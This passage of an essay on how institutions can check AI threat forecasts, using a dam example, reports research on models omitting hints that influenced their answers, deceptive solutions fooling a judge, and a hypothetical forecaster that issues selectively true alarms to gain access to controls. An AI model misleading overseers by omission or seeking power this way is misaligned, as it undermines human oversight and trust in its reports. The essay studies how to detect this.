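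As models improve, simple checks will find fewer inconsistencies. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) judged that most models already handled such logical relationships reliably. In Potash's test, the gaps for the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged less than two percentage points. But superhuman skill doesn't guarantee consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person, by rotating or mirroring positions in ways that shouldn't affect the result. In 0.6% of cases, this changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. A search designed to provoke such failures found up to nine times as many as random testing.

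Combining several models can also create inconsistencies. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists forecasts from three different models about the World Health Organization's emergency declarations in 2026. The three outcomes covered every possibility, but the forecasts of 16%, 44% and 11% add up to only 71%.

Forecasts can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that somebody who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. The dam system could remove its contradiction by raising its estimate of the chance of a cavity from 30% to 73%, without any new evidence. An institution that rewarded consistency might get more changes like this. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts followed those rules better but did not reliably become more accurate.

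In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by training a small model to reconcile groups of related forecasts using the reasoning behind them. On test questions, this reduced inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the average Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A language model without this training made the forecasts fully consistent but about 4% less accurate. Rationales can therefore help to show which of several conflicting forecasts to change, even when a model does the reconciling.

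Consistency may also be harder to fake than a convincing explanation. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a very small model rated GPT-5's deceptive solutions above its honest ones. The honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how well the solutions fitted together.

A threat forecast can change the outcome it predicts, a complication that Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. The system might give a dam a 60% chance of failing if nobody acts but a 3% chance overall, because it predicts that the operators will heed its warning. The engineers have to ask all their questions under the same assumption, or they will mistake consistent answers for contradictions.

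### The strongest evidence on the other side

An institution could require each rationale to include the best evidence against its forecast. This doesn't affect the forecast's accuracy, but it makes it harder to mislead by omission. To enforce this, the engineers could have another AI look for stronger counter-evidence, as in a debate, and penalise the forecaster if the other AI finds any.

Listing the strongest points on each side works well when a few facts are decisive, but it can create false balance when the evidence consists of many weak signs. In the earlier example of a system that looks for forty signs, a typical safe dam has twenty, which means a 0.15% risk of failure, and a typical dam that will fail has twenty-six, which means a 5.9% risk. If the rationale for each dam lists five signs present and five absent, the engineers will calculate the same 0.6% risk for both and leave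 both reservoirs full. They would do better with a single sentence giving the number of signs found.

Readers who see arguments on both sides may also settle on a probability near the middle. In experiments on common-sense questions, Palta and colleagues found that showing arguments for and against an answer had mixed effects on how plausible it seemed. They suggest the combination may push ratings towards the middle of the scale. That would be a serious error in threat forecasts, because most of the relevant probabilities are close to zero.

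### Explainers with no stake in being believed

Another approach is to change what the explaining system learns from. Separating it from the forecaster isn't enough. Kim and Lee's method did that, but its translator still earned its reward by convincing a verifier.

Forethought suggests testing whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after talking to an AI about related matters. The dam's operators could give a rationale to half their engineers, then ask all of them questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a certain drain is blocked. If those who read the rationale do worse, it is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true. Developers could also reward an explainer when its readers answer such questions correctly, rather than when they agree with it. Both methods require questions with known answers, and a system might explain the drain well but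 the risk of collapse badly.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called Scientist AI, in which a predictor learns to assign probabilities from a fixed set of data. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, including whether people believe them. The data also distinguish facts from claims, so a newspaper report that a dam is safe counts as evidence of what the newspaper wrote, not of the dam's condition.

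A separate explainer suggests statements that bear on a question, such as "there is a cavity in the foundation". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and what would follow from it. The system can then average over the possibilities to get its forecast, and show people the statements it used. When it does this, the explanation is part of the calculation rather than a defense of the result written afterwards.

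Bengio and colleagues also argue that such a predictor is unlikely to deceive people in a way that causes serious harm. It would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and its training doesn't encourage that. If it understated only the risk of collapse, its answers about cavities and water pressure might show that the estimate was too low.

The design is still largely theoretical. The paper specifies what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. Its safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. The argument also assumes that the results of using one predictor don't influence the choice of the next. An operator that renewed contracts with whichever system its engineers found most convincing would break this assumption, even if the developer had followed it.

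### Should the explanation have to be faithful?

Unlike a proof, a forecast's rationale can be better or worse depending on its author's aims, because readers have to trust the forecaster's judgement for the step from the reasons to the number.

Suppose an honest system warns engineers about 80% of the dams that will fail and 5% of those that won't, each time with a page of true and relevant reasons. Receiving such a page should multiply the engineers' odds that the dam will fail by 16, which raises a 1% risk to 14%. Another system benefits from alarms, perhaps because they lead operators to give it more access to their controls. It finds enough true facts to write an equally good page about 80% of all dams, whether or not they will fail. Its page shouldn't change the odds, even if it matches the honest system's word for word.

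Experiments suggest that AI systems often don't mention what influenced their answers. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

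Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, and individual rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 74.8% of cases, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and looser scoring, so these percentages are not fixed properties of the models.

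Young also compared models' answers with the reasoning they write beforehand. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answers in only 28.6%. Keyword searches are crude, and an answer may omit the hint just because it is short. Still, an engineer who reads only the final rationale could miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

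Forecasting models have a similar problem. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, researchers removed one news article at a time from the material a model used. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 23% of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The reasoning disclosed the influence of misleading articles that the researchers had planted much more often. On 81% of questions the model relied on these articles and cited them, so readers could have seen which bad source it was using. It relied on them without citing them on only 2.5%.

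*SAE-Audit* (2026) tested whether the evidence models cited had affected their predictions. Models predicted whether clinical trials would be completed and quoted passages from the trial plans in support. When the researchers deleted the quoted passages, DeepSeek's V4-Flash gave exactly the same probability for 37% of the plans. Some of those plans may have contained the same information elsewhere, but the result suggests that the quoted passages were not always the model's reasons.

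Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its decision about a similar patient, with or without seeing the explanation. Across 18 models, explanations eliminated 11–37% of the errors that predictors made without them. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some self-knowledge. But 5–15% of these self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

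Better models may not solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were more faithful, but Young found no clear relationship between size and faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues found one only in some model families.

The dam's engineers can test faithfulness themselves. If the system cites five of its twenty signs in support of 66%, they can delete those five from its data and run it again. The forecast should fall to 34%. If it stays at 66%, the five signs weren't the reason for it. If they keep only the five signs, the forecast should be 3.6%, and anything much higher means that the system is relying on something it didn't cite. The engineers can run these tests quickly, without waiting to see whether a dam fails.

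A rationale that fails tests of faithfulness can still point to decisive evidence, such as a sonar image of a hole in the foundation, so it makes more sense to demand faithfulness only for the part of a forecast that people have to take on trust.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Some forecasts will remain impossible to check, but the operators don't have to choose between ignoring them and acting on them fully. Suppose they can lower the water a few metres for $15 million, which halves the risk, or lower it completely for $40 million, which removes it. If the probability of a $2 billion collapse is *p*, the expected net benefits in millions of dollars are

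partial: 1,000*p* − 15; full: 2,000*p* − 40.

The partial measure is best when *p* is between 1.5% and 2.5%, so the operators could respond to the system's warning in stages.

| Evidence so far | Engineers' estimate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A warning nobody can check | 2% | Lower the water a few metres |
| Pressure rises as predicted | 14% | Lower it completely |
| Pressure doesn't rise | 0.45% | Let the reservoir refill |

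Partly lowering the reservoir halves the expected loss from waiting ten days for the gauge, but it also reduces the pressure under the dam, which could spoil the test. The engineers would have to correct for the water level or test a prediction that doesn't depend on it, for instance by drilling where the system predicts a cavity.

The same principle applies to threats that are harder to measure. An unexplained forecast of a pandemic could justify testing more hospital patients long before it justified closing borders. A forecast that a country is building a nuclear weapon would need much less evidence behind it to justify sending inspectors than to justify an invasion.

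Even modest precautions become expensive when repeated often. Fifty partial lowerings cost $750 million. They prevent $1 billion of expected damage if one warning in fifty is real, but only $250 million if one in two hundred is. A system selected for getting people to act might learn to issue many small requests that nobody challenges. Operators could limit this by setting an annual budget for acting on forecasts they can't check.

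The most serious objection is that some threats leave no time to act in stages. A computer worm can spread in minutes, and a dam with a jammed gate may fail overnight. Institutions can prepare by deciding in advance which forecasts will trigger which actions, and by testing the system's consistency and faithfulness before an emergency. They might let it disconnect a network for an hour without approval, since that is easy to undo. If only an irreversible action would work and the threat has no precedent, there may be no early prediction to wait for and no relevant record to consult. Requiring evidence would then mean ignoring some true warnings, but without that requirement institutions would take irreversible action on some false ones.
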